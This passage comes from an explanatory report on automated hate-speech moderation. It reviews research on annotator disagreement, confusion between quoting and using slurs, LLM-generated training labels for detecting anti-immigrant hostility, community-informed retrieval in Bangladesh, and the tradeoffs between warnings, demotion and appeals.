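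The 13.6% includes changes in both directions. It shows that the choice of jury matters, but not whether false positives or misses became rarer, because there were no agreed correct answers to check the moderators' juries against.

### Why the gains are usually small

A model can also try to predict how someone with a particular background would judge a post. Cai and Zafarani did this with CREHate, the dataset labelled in five countries. Their model learns a representation for each combination of traits, such as "American", "Christian" and "American Christian man", by pooling the labels of everyone who shares it. It then combines these into a representation of the individual. It beat the best existing model by an average of 1.05 percentage points across accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Precision and recall both rose by about a point, so it reduced false positives without missing more hate,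 though the gain was about one more correct judgment in every 100.

It is also unclear whether the model learned anything about culture. Cai and Zafarani gave it the phrase "These disgusting" followed by either "female" or "male". If it took account of who was under attack, it should have predicted that women would be more offended by the first version and men by the second, but it gave women the higher score both times. Perhaps women in the data were more likely to call posts hateful.

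The gains are so small partly because data is scarce. CREHate has 1,064 annotators, while the seven traits other than age allow about 91 million combinations. In the jury experiment, most people had each rated only 20 comments. Another reason is that people's backgrounds explain little of how they judge posts, as the D3CODE ratings showed. Zhang and Çöltekin could also predict disagreement only moderately well from the text.

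Scoring also matters, because most of these experiments, like the one on HateXplain, still treat the majority label as the right answer. Researchers have run a recurring competition, Learning With Disagreements, partly to find better measures. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), its second edition, covered only subjective tasks, because its organisers considered a single combined label plainly unsuitable for such tasks. It scored systems partly on how closely they predicted the split in annotators' answers. If 40% of annotators called a post hateful, a system that predicts 40% scores better than one that predicts 0%, even though both predictions match the majority label, "not hateful".

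According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), more than 130 groups registered for the second edition of LeWiDi and 30 submitted predictions. The third edition, in 2025, covered a broader range of work but drew fewer participants.

A platform that could perfectly predict how annotators would split would still have to choose whose answers count, how many jury seats each group gets and what score leads to removal. Gordon and colleagues describe the option of giving more seats to whichever group a post discusses, though Catholic jurors who took offence might then remove criticism of their church. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries so that people can object to them. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy, and that leaked data could expose jurors' private characteristics, such as sexual orientation.

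### Quoting hate and describing racism

Some false positives have little to do with disagreement among annotators. Most people can see that "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" rejects the insult it repeats. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). They paired hateful statements and misinformation with replies that human experts had written to refute them. On average, a reply repeated more than three consecutive words from the statement it answered.

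The table shows the errors on the hate speech pairs when the researchers asked each system whether a text was hateful.

| System | Replies wrongly marked as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

These models are old, and the percentages have margins of error of about 5 to 9 points. The researchers also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use in 20.0% of the replies to hate. Across both kinds of content, it wrongly marked 15.8% of the replies where it had made that mistake and 4.5% of the others. The mistake probably causes some of the wrong marks, though an unclear reply could cause both errors without one leading to the other.

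Gligorić and colleagues then wrote prompts that explain the difference between use and mention, and reported that these significantly reduced the errors. This remedy needs no new labels, but it could create a loophole if a model learned to excuse anything that looks like a quotation. Someone who writes "I'm only repeating what everyone says about immigrants" is both mentioning an insult and spreading it. The expert replies are also clearer than most arguments online, where people leave out quotation marks and answer with sarcasm.

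A study of real posts on a neighbourhood social network found that five widely used moderation systems, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged people's accounts of racism they had suffered. Human users did the same. When the researchers reworded the platform's guidelines for users, people across the political spectrum became less likely to try to silence such posts. The new wording affects the people who report posts, so a platform would still have to correct its software separately. It would also need to check that the wording didn't protect attacks on an ethnic group presented as personal stories.

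Both remedies were tested in English, but detectors also flagged counter-speech in the multilingual functional tests and in Chala's Ethiopian posts. A prompt that works in English might fail where a model can barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, as was the case for the guard models in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

### Local labels, or labels from a language model

A developer who can't reuse a good detector from another language may have to pay for labelled examples in the new one. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested how many labels are needed and whether a language model can supply them. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and used a language model to pick out 25,974 about immigration. Annotators then had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration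 policy.

In a pilot, people asked to judge in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.175). The team therefore asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these people negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49, which is still low but slightly above the 0.38 for the German refugee tweets.

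The researchers trained four small classifiers on different sets of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. With 530 human labels, costing $44, and training comments chosen because the classifier was unsure about them, macro-F1 was between 70.3 and 71.4. Choosing comments this way did not reliably beat picking them at random. With 3,800 human labels, costing $316, macro-F1 was between 72.5 and 74.0. A developer with little money could therefore get most of the benefit from a few hundred labels. German is an easier case than most because good pretrained models exist for it and a language model had already found the relevant comments.

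Labels from GPT-5.2 were much cheaper, at $28 for the whole collection. For three of the four models, classifiers trained on these 24,774 labels scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than those trained on the 3,800 human labels. The two sources gave similar results with equal numbers of labels, so most of the advantage came from the number of labels rather than their quality.

The improvement did not increase false positives when the labels came from GPT-5.2. These classifiers wrongly marked 111 to 124 test comments as hostile, compared with 118 to 150 for those trained on human labels, and two of the four also missed fewer hostile comments. Classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, missed fewer hostile comments but wrongly marked 148 to 170. About 800 of the test comments weren't hostile, so even the lowest false-positive rate was around 14%, far too high for automatic deletion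 from an ordinary feed.

The averages also hide two problems that matter for political speech:

- Every language model marked far more comments about border control as hostile than people did. For GPT-5.2 the gap was 49 percentage points. Few comments in the test were on this topic, so the overall scores barely changed, but a platform using these labels could delete a lot of criticism of border policy.
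- Classifiers trained on the models' labels were more confident in their mistakes. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5. A platform that sends only doubtful cases to reviewers would catch fewer of these mistakes.

The wording of the task also mattered. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the comments as hostile when the team asked for the two separate answers, and 30.2% when they asked for one overall judgment. The model seems to have reacted to negative words near a mention of immigration.

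One weakness is that the team used GPT-5.2's own labels from the one-question version to choose the comments for people to judge. Hakimi and colleagues point out that people relabelled every comment from scratch and rejected about half of that version's positive labels. They still think people need to label the test set. Without human labels, nobody would have noticed the problem with border control.

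### Knowledge from the communities concerned

Labels record people's decisions but not their reasons. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried giving a language model the reasons. They worked with 22 members of two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Chakma, an Indigenous people who live mostly in the south-eastern hills. Over a month in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, the participants shared 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained the harm. Most of the examples contained no open hostility, so they are generally milder than hate speech.

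When a user enters a text, the software searches this collection for the passages closest in meaning and passes them to GPT-4 with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A community can correct or extend the collection without retraining the model, and a reviewer can see which explanation the answer is based on.

In one example, the writer of a post told people who were demanding that the army leave the hills that they "don't know much". Without the community's material, GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in the post. With it, GPT-4 called the remark dismissive and suggested a politer version, and an expert on Indigenous rights from the minority preferred this answer. Both versions missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women that the writer of another post had abbreviated in Latin letters.

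The evaluation doesn't show that retrieval makes a detector more accurate. The test texts came from the same collection that the software searches, so it could look up a text's own explanation, which it couldn't do with a new post. Only two experts checked the answers, on ten posts. The team also didn't test a set of harmless posts, so the rate of false positives is unknown, and retrieval could well raise it. Opposing the army's withdrawal is a political opinion, and a system that deleted every remark a minority found dismissive would remove much ordinary argument.

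Mod-Guide gives writers advice instead of deleting their posts. Writers can ignore the advice if it is wrong, but people who mean to offend can ignore it too. Das and colleagues asked 15 people which style of feedback they found most useful, and preferences differed between Bengali and Indigenous participants. They didn't measure whether anyone rewrote a post.

### Warnings, reduced visibility and appeals

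Advice is one of several actions that make a false positive less costly without making the detector any better. The calculation that Bakalar and colleagues used for deletion can be extended to these. Suppose that leaving up a hateful post does one unit of harm and deleting a harmless one does ten. Putting a warning screen over a post might prevent half the harm if it is hateful and do half a unit of harm if it isn't. For 100 posts that each have a 70% chance of being hateful, the results would be:

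| Action | Harm prevented | Harm done to harmless posts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the posts up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a warning | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Delete them | 70 | 300 | −230 |

With these figures, the platform should leave a post alone if the chance that it is hateful is below 50%, add a warning between 50% and 95%, and delete it above that. Without the warning option, the cut-off for deletion would be 91%. With it, the platform would delete fewer harmless posts, but some hateful posts that it would have deleted would get a warning instead.

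The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much harm a warning prevents. A warning may prevent a good deal of harm when a stranger might stumble on an insult, but it does little for someone whose address is in the post. The calculation also requires scores that are calibrated in every language.

Authors also can't appeal when a platform shows their posts to fewer people without telling them. Because this penalty seems light, a platform may apply it to far more posts. If it demotes 20 harmless posts for each one it used to delete, the total harm could rise even though each mistake does less harm.

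Unlike the other remedies, easier appeals correct mistakes after the detector has acted. They add to missed hate only when a reviewer restores real abuse. In the earlier invented example, the detector wrongly removed 2,000 posts in each language, and appeals restored 50 in one and 600 in the other. Raising the first figure to 600 would restore another 550 posts without any change to the detector. But 1,400 would stay down in each language, so appeals can't make up for an inaccurate detector.

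The speed of appeals also matters, as the late return of the Iranian protest cartoon showed. A platform could keep a disputed post up behind a warning until someone has reviewed the appeal. Harmless posts would lose fewer readers, but abusive posts would also stay up during the wait if the people who posted them appealed.
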